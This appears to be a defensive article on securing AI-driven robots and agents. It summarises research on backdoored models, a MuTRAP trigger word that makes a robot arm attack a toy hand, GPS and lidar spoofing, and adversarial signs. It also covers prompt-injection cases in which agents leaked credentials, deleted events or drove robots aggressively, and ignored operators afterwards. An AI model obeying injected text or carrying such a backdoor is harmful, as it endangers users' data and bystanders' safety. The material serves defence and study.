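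A safe weights file may still come with a separate script that the loading software offers to run. Other formats include code by design. Guyomard and colleagues note that TorchScript files, for example, contain a folder of code. If a model is available only in an unsafe format, the manufacturer should convert it on an isolated computer that holds no secrets.

### Checking the model at each handover

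The robot manufacturer can combine these protections in five steps:

1. Record the model's origin and every later change to it in the AI bill of materials.
2. Accept only file formats that cannot run code, and review any accompanying scripts.
3. Sign each version and have the robot check its hash, or fingerprint, every time it loads the model.
4. Test the model after every fine-tune and again after compression, using the exact file that the robots will run.
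5. Keep a known good version, and confirm that it still works with the current firmware and that the robot's rollback protection allows it.

Fine-tuning and compression each produce a new file that the supplier's signature doesn't cover. The manufacturer has to sign the new file itself and record which file it came from. Without that record, it can't tell which of its models are affected if the supplier later discovers a backdoor.

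A valid signature proves who issued a model, but not that the model is free of backdoors. If an employee of the supplier plants one before release, the supplier will sign the poisoned file and every later signature check will succeed.

Testing may miss the backdoor too. Suppose the blue mug that triggers it appears in one warehouse scene in 100,000. A test on 1,000 random scenes would have only about a 1% chance of including the mug. Even if the mug did appear, one more failure would not stand out, because the arm already fails 71% of the time. Ten failures in a row would be suspicious, since they would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, but a tester would first have to think of repeating the task with the mug in view.

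Running the old and new versions on the same scenes can reveal a backdoor introduced by the latest fine-tune, but not one that both versions inherited from the same base model. Returning to the old version wouldn't remove an inherited backdoor either. The manufacturer should also keep a fallback that doesn't derive from that model, even if only a simple program that lowers the arm and drives the robot to a parking bay.

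## Detecting false sensor signals and altered scenes

A robot running the model its manufacturer signed can still do the wrong thing if an attacker changes what its sensors receive. The attacker can jam a sensor, covering the real signal with noise so that the receiver gets nothing usable, or spoof it, sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. Jamming is usually easier to detect because the machine loses a signal it should have, while a spoofed receiver shows no fault and reports a wrong position or distance.

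An attacker can also leave the signals alone and put an adversarial example in the scene, such as a printed pattern. (Written signs that a language model obeys as commands exploit a different weakness.)

### False satellite positions

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The receiver can't reply to a satellite to check who is transmitting, and civilian signals are unencrypted. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) explains that a false signal only has to be slightly stronger than the real one for a drone to use it.

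The survey includes two incidents. Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011. According to the survey, the attacker jammed the drone's GPS reception and then fed it false positions until it landed. Iran gave that explanation, but US officials at the time blamed a malfunction. In 2012, an S-100 drone hit its ground control vehicle during a test flight in South Korea, killing one person and injuring two. The South Korean military reportedly investigated whether North Korean interference with GPS had caused the crash, so the attack is only suspected.

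### Lidar at road speed

A lidar measures distance by sending out a laser pulse and timing its reflection. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, to an object 30 metres away and back. An attacker who shines another laser into the receiver can make the lidar record a nonexistent object or miss a real one.

For years, researchers spoofed lidar only over short distances, against sensors that were stationary or moving at no more than 5 km/h. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues did so at speeds of up to 60 km/h and distances of up to 110 metres. They used an infrared camera to find the lidar by its laser light, a motorised mount to follow it, and two lasers.

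On a private road, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The researchers measured how often the detection software missed the pedestrian. They repeated the test with a second lidar, the Hesai AT128, which has a defence called pulse fingerprinting. The results at 60 km/h were:

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
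|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 m | 0% missed | 96% missed | 51% missed | 50% missed |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The result for the Livox Horizon is worrying because a car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, plus the distance it travels during any reaction time. The result for the AT128 is harder to interpret. Between 20 and 30 metres, the software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so the attack had no measurable effect at that range.

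The 60 km/h runs tested detection only, with a human at the wheel. For the full test, Sato and colleagues used a small vehicle running Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car. Under attack, at 5 km/h, it hit the car. In another run, at 15 km/h, it stopped for a nonexistent wall. Given the detection results, an attack at road speed seems likely to cause a crash, but nobody has demonstrated one. The researchers also did not test a commercial robotaxi, which may have other defences.

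A lidar that uses pulse fingerprinting usually sends pulses in pairs, varies the gap between them as a code, and rejects reflections with the wrong gap. Manufacturers introduced the technique to stop lidars interfering with each other, and the code is so simple that a rapid stream of false pulses can match it by chance. A longer code would be harder to match, but it would need more laser power, which can harm eyes, or leave less power for detecting distant objects.

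The attack that hid the pedestrian is a form of jamming aimed at one part of the scene, and it leaves a distinctive random scatter of points. Sato and colleagues think software could detect this scatter fairly easily, and *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) also describes jamming as typically detectable because the density of points changes abruptly. Recovering the lost scene is much harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) proposes rebuilding it from the full waveform of the returning light, since the finished points are close to random noise. However, customers cannot access the waveform on most commercial lidars.

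### Altered signs and commercial cars

Attacks on cameras need much less equipment, often only a printer. Several research groups have designed stickers that make a model fail to detect a stop sign, and reported high success rates against models that anyone can download. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same attacks worked on commercially sold cars.

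Researchers borrowed or rented four popular car models and drove them at 5 mph past stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs on the roof of a car park. They tested three published attacks, each designed against two different public AI models, and ran each of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and car three times. Only two combinations worked, both of them every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6%.

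One likely reason is that three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had driven past it, even if it had been visible for only a second and then gone for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed every time the car could detect the sign. If the car gets five independent looks, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time succeeds on all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a false sign, because one success is enough. An attack that works on 20% of looks succeeds at least once in five looks 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

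Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the only car that was fooled had it. The manufacturers' models probably also differ from the public models used to design the attacks. Even when an attack causes detection errors, the car may still drive the same way. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made more than 70% of detections fail without changing the complete driving system's behavior.

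Two of the same researchers later helped show that a published failure gives little protection. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that resemble street art or advertisements but that a car's model classifies as traffic signs. Only 21% of the people they asked mistook the pictures for real signs. Two commercial cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs.

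This result is consistent with the earlier one, because making a false sign appear is the easier task for an attacker when cars have memory. It shows only that the sign appeared on the car's display, not that the car braked. In a simulator, a self-driving car stopped for the new pictures in all ten runs and for the older ones in none, mainly because the new pictures worked from further away. Wang and colleagues' low success rate therefore applies only to the attacks they tested, and an attacker who reads their paper can choose another goal or design a better pattern.

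### A drone, a parked car and other recent attacks

Some camera attacks already work on commercial products. Many drones that follow a person judge distance by how large the person appears in the picture, and fly closer if the person seems to shrink. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern on an umbrella that made the tracking model draw a smaller box around its target, so the drone approached until someone could catch it or it crashed. The umbrella worked every time on a drone the researchers had built, whose model they knew. Commercial drones from DJI and HoverAir were also caught or crashed. A separate distance sensor would have shown that the person was not moving away.

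The evidence for the newest attacks on cars is weaker. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a pattern for a parked car that looks different from each angle, so that a passing vehicle's model detects the parked car as moving. The pattern caused hard braking in up to 87.5% of tests, but these used recorded drives, so no real vehicle braked. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that a camouflage pattern hid a 1:18 scale vehicle from three types of detection model in 66% to 73% of physical tests. The success rate was lower than in the simulator because the simulated scenes did not match the real ones.

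### A consistency test, worked through

Attackers can adapt their patterns and signals, so many defences check for readings that disagree with other evidence, however the attack works. The consistency test in a position filter is an example.

Suppose a delivery robot gets a satellite position once a second and also has an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. The inertial sensor is accurate for short periods, but its errors build up, while satellite errors do not. A Kalman filter combines the two. Each second it predicts the robot's position from the previous position and the inertial readings, then moves the prediction part of the way towards the satellite reading.

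The difference between the satellite reading and the prediction is called the innovation, v. Even without an attack it is rarely zero, because both the prediction and the reading contain errors. The filter also calculates S, the covariance of the innovation, which describes how large those differences should normally be. The test score is:

score = v′S⁻¹v

Here v′ is v written as a row and S⁻¹ is the inverse of S. If the expected variance is 4 square metres in each direction and the errors in the two directions are unrelated, this becomes:

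score = (east–west difference² + north–south difference²) ÷ 4

If the two-dimensional errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that a genuine reading scores above a threshold T is e^(−T/2). For a chance of 1%, the alarm sounds when a score exceeds T = −2 × ln(0.01), or about 9.21.

Suppose an attacker suddenly shifts the satellite position 10 metres east. The score is 10² ÷ 4 = 25, well above the threshold. Only about one in 270,000 genuine readings would score that high.

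At one reading a second, a 99% threshold produces about 36 false alarms an hour. Raising the threshold to 27.6 would cut this to about one in 12 days, but the 10-metre jump would go undetected. Keeping the lower threshold and requiring three high scores in a row is better. If the errors are independent, three high scores in a row also occur by chance about once in a million readings, and waiting for them delays the alarm by only two seconds. Near tall buildings the errors are not independent, because reflected signals can shift the measured position for minutes at a time, so an engineer has to set the rule using data from the robot's route.

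The filter should ignore readings that fail the test, but without satellite corrections its prediction becomes less certain and S grows. Once the variance in each direction reaches 11 square metres, the same 10-metre error scores only 9.1 and passes. An attacker could therefore keep transmitting until the filter accepts the false readings. After an alarm, the robot should confirm its position some other way before it uses satellite readings again.

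### What catches a slow drift

A careful attacker would move the false position gradually. If it moves by 0.2 metres a second and the filter follows it, each innovation is about 0.2 metres and the score is 0.2² ÷ 4 = 0.01, which is too low to trigger an alarm. After 100 seconds, the estimated position is wrong by 20 metres.

Jung and Yoon (2025), in *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor*, describe a test that adds up the innovations. Genuine errors point in all directions and mostly cancel out, while a drift always points the same way. After n readings, the sum should have a variance of about 4n in each direction, and the drift has added 0.2n metres. Ignoring random noise, the score for the sum is:

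(0.2n)² ÷ 4n = 0.01n

The accumulated score passes the threshold of 9.21 after 922 seconds, when the position is wrong by 184 metres. The test detects the drift much sooner if the filter corrects its position more cautiously. If the filter moves only a tenth of the way towards each reading, it falls behind the drift until the innovation settles at about 2 metres. Each score is then only 1, but the accumulated score passes the threshold after about 23 seconds, when the false signal is less than 5 metres off. A filter that relies heavily on satellites is therefore easier to mislead with a slow drift.

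An independent estimate catches the drift more reliably. The robot can also track its position using only its wheels and inertial sensor, without correcting the result from satellite readings. After 60 seconds, this estimate and the satellite position are 12 metres apart. If the difference has an expected variance of 9 square metres in each direction, the score is 144 ÷ 9 = 16 and the alarm sounds. Even phones, which have cheap inertial sensors, could make this kind of comparison. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) describes a method that compares average values from the two sources over a chosen period.

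The second record also accumulates errors, so a slow enough drift can be mistaken for them. The robot needs to reset the record regularly at a place it can recognise, such as a building corner marked on its map.

Jung and Yoon also designed an attack on the inertial comparison. Their spoofing device attaches to the vehicle and uses its own inertial sensor to make the false positions follow the vehicle's real movements. They report that it avoided detection in experiments based on PX4, a widely used drone autopilot. Inspecting the vehicle before each trip should reveal the device, and comparing the reported position with a known landmark should reveal the error.

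The same kind of comparison can protect a machine that locates itself by lidar. The machine works out how far it has moved by matching each scan to earlier ones. Attacks on this process used to work mainly in open places with few features. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that moves false points in a pattern that misleads the matching even among buildings. In simulations based on a university campus, it caused a position error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for an older method. With a real laser and lidar indoors, it succeeded in nearly all trials.

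The defence proposed by Nagata and colleagues compares the speed and direction calculated from the lidar with those from inertial sensors or wheels, and switches to the latter when they disagree. In simulation, 96% of its alarms were real (its precision) and it detected 97% of the attacks (its recall). Its precision would be much lower in daily use, where attacks are rare. If half of the test readings were under attack, about 4% of normal readings set off an alarm. At that rate, if only one reading in 1,000 were under attack, 100,000 readings would produce 97 real alarms and about 4,000 false ones. Nagata and colleagues also found it difficult to choose the best settings for a route they did not know in advance.

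### Choosing between defences

Comparing sensors is only one option. The main defences differ in what they cost and how often they raise a false alarm:

| Defence | Main cost | False alarms | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing different sensors | Extra sensors and calibration, unless the machine already has them | Frequent if rain, dirt or reflections affect one sensor | An attack on both sensors |
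| Signal authentication | New sensors or receivers | Few | Jamming and altered scenes |
| Map checks | Keeping the map up to date | Roadworks and new signs | People, vehicles and anything else not on the map |
| Training on altered images | Computing time and repeated testing | No alarm, but the model may misread more ordinary scenes | Patterns unlike those in training |

Comparing sensors protects against the widest range of attacks, but the designer has to decide what the machine does when the sensors disagree. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians, each reports a non-existent obstacle once every 1,000 km, and their errors are independent. A vehicle that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle misses only 0.01% of pedestrians, but it brakes unnecessarily twice every 1,000 km. If it brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, it almost never brakes unnecessarily,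 but it misses about 2% of pedestrians.

Suppose one vehicle brakes when either its camera or its lidar reports an obstacle, and a second brakes only when both do. If an attacker hides pedestrians from the lidar, the first vehicle still has its camera and misses 1% of them, while the second misses them all. If the attacker adds a false obstacle to the lidar data, the first vehicle stops every time and the second is unaffected. For a slow robot among people, braking when either sensor reports an obstacle is usually the better choice. On a motorway, an unnecessary stop can itself cause a crash, so slowing down while the sensors collect more data may be safer.

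Adding more sensors of the same type helps less than it seems. Sato and colleagues point out that vehicles with several lidars usually cover each area with only one, to avoid interference. Sensors of different types are harder to deceive at the same time, though *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes an attack that places the same false object in the camera image and the lidar data. The paper tested this only by inserting the object into recorded data. A physical attack would require precisely coordinating a laser with electromagnetic interference to the camera.

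Signal authentication raises few false alarms because it checks a code instead of judging whether a reading is plausible. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) described randomised lidar pulses as probably the most appealing defence because they are cheap and detect false signals quickly. Sato and colleagues later showed that a simple code isn't enough, but they still recommend lidars with this feature because it forces attackers to use better equipment. Operators of navigation satellites can also sign their messages, as Europe's Galileo does, but an attacker can still shift the calculated position by recording the signal and resending it slightly later.

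If a vehicle already has a detailed map, checking signs against it would catch a false 5 km/h sign on a motorway with almost no extra computation. But temporary signs are often the most important ones, and a vehicle that ignored every sign missing from its map would drive through roadworks at full speed. If a sign doesn't match the map, the vehicle should therefore check it again rather than overrule the camera.

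Training on altered images means adding such images to the training data with the correct labels. It needs no new hardware, so it suits a small drone with one camera, but an attacker can look for a pattern that the training did not include. Some engineers instead add a second model to find and remove suspicious patterns. Ma and colleagues tested several such models against their false signs. One, called NutNet, reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but the car's model then recognised only 4% of genuine signs. Another, NAPGuard, left 97% of genuine signs recognisable but let 83% of the attacks through. Neither would be acceptable in a car, but a buyer who saw only the better figure for each could easily have thought they were.

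If the hypothetical company's warehouse robots navigate by lidar, it could start by comparing the movement measured by the lidar with the movement measured at the wheels, since that needs only software. It should record the alarms raised by mismatches for a month before using them to stop robots. With 200 robots running around the clock and each checked once a second, a false alarm rate of one in a million checks would cause about 17 unnecessary stops a day.

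## Limiting the effect of malicious instructions

An attacker who can put text where a model will read it may be able to choose the model's next action, whether the model answers a company's email or picks a landing site for a drone. Comparing sensors doesn't help when a camera correctly reads a sign containing malicious instructions and the model then follows them. Nobody has found a reliable way to stop models from following such instructions, so much of the defence consists of limiting what a model can do if it follows them.

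### Why a model follows the wrong instructions

A language model processes its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to find the cheapest replacement wheels for a warehouse robot. The software around the model combines the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the text of a shop's web page into one sequence. If the page contains hidden instructions for AI assistants to email the company's supplier list to a stranger, the model may follow them as well as the employee's request.

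Developers put markers between the parts, but a marker is only another token. The model has learned from examples to treat the text after a marker differently, and nothing forces it to. The developer also can't simply stop the page from influencing the agent, because the agent has to read the prices to choose the wheels.

A robot's camera feeds the same sequence. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write a model that handles both pictures and text as:

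y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

Here f_v turns the image I into numbers, f_t does the same for the written orders p, and the language model f_l combines the two to produce the output y. Suppose the orders send a delivery robot to bay 4 and the image shows a sign that reads "Bay 4 closed, use gate 2". Both texts reach f_l in the same form, with no reliable mark to show that the operator wrote the orders and a stranger may have written the sign. The sign may also be genuine, so a robot that ignored all such signs would sometimes drive into a building site.

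*AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026* (Rousseau, 2026) describes a case at the games company Roblox in which a hidden instruction in a problem report on the code-sharing site GitHub led Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to upload Roblox credentials to a public repository. The security software on Roblox's computers did not detect the upload, probably because a permitted program was using access it was supposed to have. Rousseau does not say whether an outsider or a tester planted the instruction. Either way, the agent could read both untrusted text and credentials, and it could publish files without anyone's approval.

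Researchers have also shown that malicious instructions to an office assistant can affect equipment in a building. Conference Intel's *Invoking Gemini for Workspace Agents with a Simple Google Calendar Invite* describes 14 attacks on Google's Gemini assistant in 2025, all starting from instructions in the titles of calendar invitations. When people then used the assistant for routine tasks, it deleted events, leaked email, opened connected windows and turned on a boiler. Google has since added protections.

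### Signs that redirect drones and cars

Burbano and colleagues tested how well printed signs work as attacks on machines directed by a language model. Their attacker has no access to the machine or its network, but knows the model's standing instructions and can test signs on the same model beforehand. A program searched for wording and colours that worked across many pictures of a scene, and the researchers then tested the signs on pictures the program had not used.

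They chose three tasks. A drone had to pick the safer of two roofs for an emergency landing, a second drone had to find a particular police car, and a self-driving system had to decide what to do near pedestrians. For a fourth test they printed the signs and put them in front of a small robotic car whose path another vehicle blocked. The table gives the share of pictures for which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted:

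| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving near pedestrians | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robotic car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robotic car, sign beside the route | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

InternVL, a smaller model that anyone can download, often gave the dangerous answer even without a sign, so adding one raised its rate of dangerous answers in the driving test by only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made fewer mistakes without a sign and many more with one, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading of text. Both models are now old, and newer ones may resist the attack better, but models that improve only at reading could be easier to attack.

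The percentages for the robotic car are based on the model's commands in response to photographs taken by the car, not on collisions. In a more complete test, a simulated drone flew the whole approach. It always landed on the safe roof until the researchers put a sign reading "Safe to land" on the dangerous one, which it then chose in 92% of runs.

In one of the robotic car tests, GPT-4o identified in its written reasoning that moving forward could cause a crash, but then treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. A simple distance sensor able to stop the car would have prevented the collision. The drone needed a second check for people on the roof, made by a system that doesn't read signs.

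A quick test with a handwritten notice could make a system seem safer than it is. In the landing task, the researchers' phrases misled GPT-4o in about a quarter of pictures when the colours were plain, compared with 73% when the program also chose the colours.

### What the sentence did to the Unitree robot

Press reports of hackers taking over a humanoid robot by voice combine several different attacks. Qu, Xu and Xiao of the security company Darknavy described the voice attack in *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at a hacker conference in Hamburg in December 2025. A single spoken or typed sentence made the AI agent in a Unitree humanoid run commands with root access. According to *39C3*, heise's report on the talk, the agent used the language model behind ChatGPT to turn speech into actions.

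The researchers could take over any internet-connected G1 by combining this with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service. They also controlled robots through an unencrypted radio link, which involved no language model. Unitree told them that only its next generation of hardware could fix the radio link.

The violent movements had other causes. Heise reports that the punches shown in Hamburg came from firmware the researchers had altered. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* describes a contest in Shanghai at which compromised robots spread attacks to others. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) reports that Darknavy also showed a Unitree humanoid to a reporter, and that after about a minute the robot rushed at the reporter swinging its fist. Qiao describes a remote takeover followed by direct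 control of the motors, and doesn't mention a voice command.

The voice attack therefore gave access to the robot's computer, and the root cause was that the agent had far too much power. An assistant that turns speech into movements needs a list of movements but not the ability to run arbitrary system commands. Without that ability, the sentence could at worst have produced an unwanted movement from the list.

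### Speech and QR codes at Black Hat

The research group BT6 produced movement directly, using a method it named "kinetic prompt injection" in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* that the group used a four-legged Unitree Go2 directed by versions 1.6 and 2.0 of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER model. The attack used only the robot's camera and microphone, with no stolen password or altered firmware.

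In one experiment, people spoke phrases near the robot, and the researchers compared its behaviour before, during and after. The robot became more aggressive. In another, the robot read a QR code containing an instruction to find a person in black shoes, run up and jump, and its behaviour then changed markedly. The talk is evidence that such attacks can work on a real machine, but Antipov gives no success rates.

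BT6 also found that the Go2's firmware contained a skill named attack_people() and a command for turning off obstacle avoidance. The group concluded that giving the model conflicting roles could disable object detection. A model should have no tool that turns off its own safety system. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 reads gauges for Spot's customers. An instruction injected through a photograph of a gauge might produce a false reading, but the gauge-reading service does not require the model to control Spot's legs.

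Some of BT6's failures continued after the attacker stopped, because the robot ignored, delayed or reinterpreted the operator's later commands. An emergency stop must therefore bypass the model completely. A spoken "stop" that the model has to interpret is convenient but should not count as a safety device.

### The kitchen robot was poisoned beforehand

A fourth demonstration, in which a robot moved to cut a toy hand, often appears alongside these, but it attacked the planner's training instead. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025; presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2026) describes many robots sharing one large language model on a server. Each robot adds a small set of learned numbers that adapts the model to its job. The researchers did not change the large model, but trained these small sets on data that was usually about 10% poisoned.

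The planner then worked normally until a request contained a nonsense word such as "herical". Across seven language models, this trigger word produced the complete harmful plan in 97.3% to 100% of planning tests, while at least 99.4% of ordinary requests still produced safe plans. In the physical demonstration, a robot arm on a wheeled base received a request that contained the trigger word and asked it to serve an apple. It put the apple on a board, picked up a toy knife and moved to attack a toy hand.

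Checks on the training data would have addressed the cause. Testing might help too, because in a version with ten triggers, unrelated words also set off the harmful plan 2.5% of the time. If each word is an independent trial, testing 100 nonsense words would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰) of exposing that backdoor. Separating orders from outside text would not have helped, because the backdoor was in the part of the system the owner trusted. Limiting what the arm may do with a knife works against both kinds of attack.

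### Comparing the defences

Six defences are in use or under study. They differ most in whether they offer a guarantee or only make an attack less likely:

| Defence | What it guarantees | Useful work it prevents | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist | Nothing, though fewer attacks succeed | Following some genuine requests in documents and on signs | Wording unlike the training examples |
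| Filtering text | Removal of known patterns | Handling harmless text that resembles an attack | Rewording, other languages, material that arrives later |
| Separating trusted from untrusted data | Outside text can't add steps to the plan | Tasks whose steps depend on outside text | False information inside a permitted step |
| Least privilege | The agent can't use access it lacks | Any task that needs that access | Misuse of the access that remains |
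| Human confirmation | Certain actions wait for a person | Fast or unattended work | Tired people and misleading descriptions |
| Limits outside the model | The machine stays within a set speed, force and area | Fast or heavy work | Harm that is possible within the limits |

Each guarantee assumes that the surrounding software has no flaw that lets an attacker switch the defence off.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) that models be trained on examples to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything a tool returns. This training adds little computation when the model is used, and it protects every product built on the model. But an attacker can keep trying, and can easily send 100 emails. If a model resists 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about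 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Filters also struggle against attackers who adapt. The signs that Burbano and colleagues tested also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so a list of suspicious English phrases would have missed some of them. NVIDIA describes a case in which the built-in protections of Cursor, a programming agent, blocked a command hidden in a GitHub issue. But the same agent installed a malicious software package from a proposed code change, and a program hidden in the package ran during installation. The filter had checked the text before the agent fetched the file containing that program.

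A robot's designer could go further and remove all text from the camera image. This would block malicious instructions on signs, but it would also prevent a self-driving car from reading a road worker's sign.

### CaMeL and the separation of plans from data

A design called CaMeL, by researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, accepts that the model reading outside text may follow it, and removes that model's power to act. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose the invented warehouse company asks such an agent to answer a customer's email about a late delivery:

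1. One model sees only the company's request. It writes a short program that reads the email, finds the order number, looks up the order and sends the delivery date to the customer.
2. A second model reads the email and returns the order number. It has no tools.
3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the steps and labels every value with where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against rules the company has written, such as "an order's details may go only to the customer who placed it".

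An instruction in the email to send out the whole customer list has no effect, because the program has no such step and the model that read the instruction can't add one. But the attacker can still influence the order number. If the email leads the second model to return somebody else's order number, the program will look up that order, and only the rule in the last step stops the details from going to the attacker.

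On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these guarantees, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% completed by an agent without the defence. The guarantees are worth that small loss for an agent that handles payments or medical records, though a company also has to write the rules and keep them up to date.

The design doesn't suit jobs whose steps depend on outside text. If the employee asks the agent to "do whatever this email asks", the first model can't write the steps in advance. CaMeL also can't stop an email from causing a false summary, since the summary is a permitted result.

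That second gap is serious for robots. The sign "Safe to land" is a false statement rather than an order. In a drone built on the same principle, separation would protect the plan (look at both roofs, choose the clear one, land), but the drone would still choose the crowded roof because the model that examines the picture would return the wrong answer.

### Removing one ability at a time

Least privilege is easier to judge with a particular agent in mind. Suppose the warehouse company's agent reads email from outside, can see the records of 50,000 customers and can send messages. An attacker writes to it with hidden text that asks for the customer list. All three abilities are necessary for this theft, so removing any one prevents it, but each removal leaves something else:

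| Ability removed | Attack that disappears | Attack that remains | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading outside email | A stranger emails an instruction | Instructions hidden in a record, such as a customer's delivery note | Automatic handling of enquiries |
| Seeing customer records | Theft of the customer list | Fraudulent messages from the company's address | Answers about particular orders |
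| Sending messages | Mailing records out, and fraud by email | A false summary that misleads an employee | Replies without an employee |

With the third option, the company should also prevent the agent's summaries from loading images or links from the internet, because opening a web address can send out data contained in the address.

Removing an ability entirely may make the agent useless, so the company would probably prefer to narrow what the agent can do. Allowing the agent to reply only to the person who wrote would not stop this attack, because that person is the attacker. Restricting which records the agent can see works better. An ordinary program can look up the sender's address before the model starts, give the model only that customer's record, and send the reply to the address on file. The attacker can then obtain at most their own record. Forging a customer's address doesn't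 help, because the reply goes to the real customer.

The agent should also process each email without any memory of earlier ones. Otherwise, a malicious instruction in one message could stay in memory and alter the agent's answer to the next customer.

All this requires the agent to have its own identity. If it logs in with a sales manager's account, the database can't distinguish between them and has to allow the agent everything the manager may do. With a separate account, the company can set narrower permissions, see in its logs which actions were the agent's, and block the agent without locking out the manager. Each task should have its own credential, which expires within minutes. A separate program should hold this credential and attach it to permitted requests, so that the model never receives it and can't be made to reveal it.

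Roblox's response to its incident included separating credentials in this way, limiting the files and network addresses the agent can reach, and monitoring its behaviour. If the credentials had been out of the agent's reach, it could not have followed the instruction on GitHub to upload them.

Least privilege can fail in the software around the model. Rousseau lists a talk by Check Point researchers Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal, who found that injected text can exploit the memory and planning code of common agent frameworks even when the agent has no tools. Rousseau's employer sells protection for agents, but the warning is reasonable because that code often has more access than the model. NVIDIA recommends running fully autonomous agents in isolated virtual machines with little network access, which also limits the damage from such flaws.

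### Asking a person first

Human confirmation works well for rare and important actions. If the company's agent writes 300 replies a day and an employee spends 20 seconds checking each one, the checks take 100 minutes, and the employee may start approving replies without reading them. If only refunds, attachments and changes of address need approval, and there are ten of these a day, checking them at the same pace takes under four minutes.

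The employee approving an action has to see what it will really do. If the model describes its own action, an injected instruction can change the description too, so "send the invoice to the customer" may hide a different recipient. Ordinary code should therefore display the actual address and files. The approval step can also be flawed. Elad Meged of Novee Security tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agents that run unattended in company workflows and, according to Rousseau, found failures in approval and other stages.

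A robot can wait for confirmation before leaving its assigned area, but not when it has half a second to decide whether to brake.

### Limits the model can't change

A checker outside the model can compare every movement command with fixed limits before the command reaches the motors. The checker doesn't interpret language, so malicious text can't change how it applies those limits. For the warehouse robot in the loading bay, it might keep the robot inside the marked area, cap its pushing force, and slow it to 0.3 metres a second when a person is within two metres.

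The speed rule has a large effect because the energy of a moving body grows with the square of its speed:

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

A 50-kilogram robot has about 56 joules of kinetic energy at 1.5 metres a second and 2.25 joules, one twenty-fifth as much, at 0.3 metres a second. The model can still steer the slower robot into a person, but the impact is much weaker and the person has more time to move.

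The checker must get its information independently of the model. If it relies on the model's output to determine that nobody is nearby, an attack on the model also defeats the checker. The checker also needs its own small processor, with limits that can be changed only through a cable connection. If an attacker can gain root access to a robot by speaking to it, they can switch off a checker running on the same computer.

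Limits on a robot's speed and force also hinder its ordinary work. A robot that slows down for every passer-by may take twice as long to finish a job in a busy bay, and a limit on force may prevent it from opening a heavy door. Managers will be tempted to relax the limits, and they should record the decision when they do.

Even at low speed, a robot can cut a person's hand with a knife, and a drone can land on a crowded roof. Designers can add rules for particular actions, such as forbidding a robot to cut while a person is within reach or allowing a drone to land only at approved sites. The number of such rules grows quickly in a home, where almost any object can be dangerous in the wrong place.

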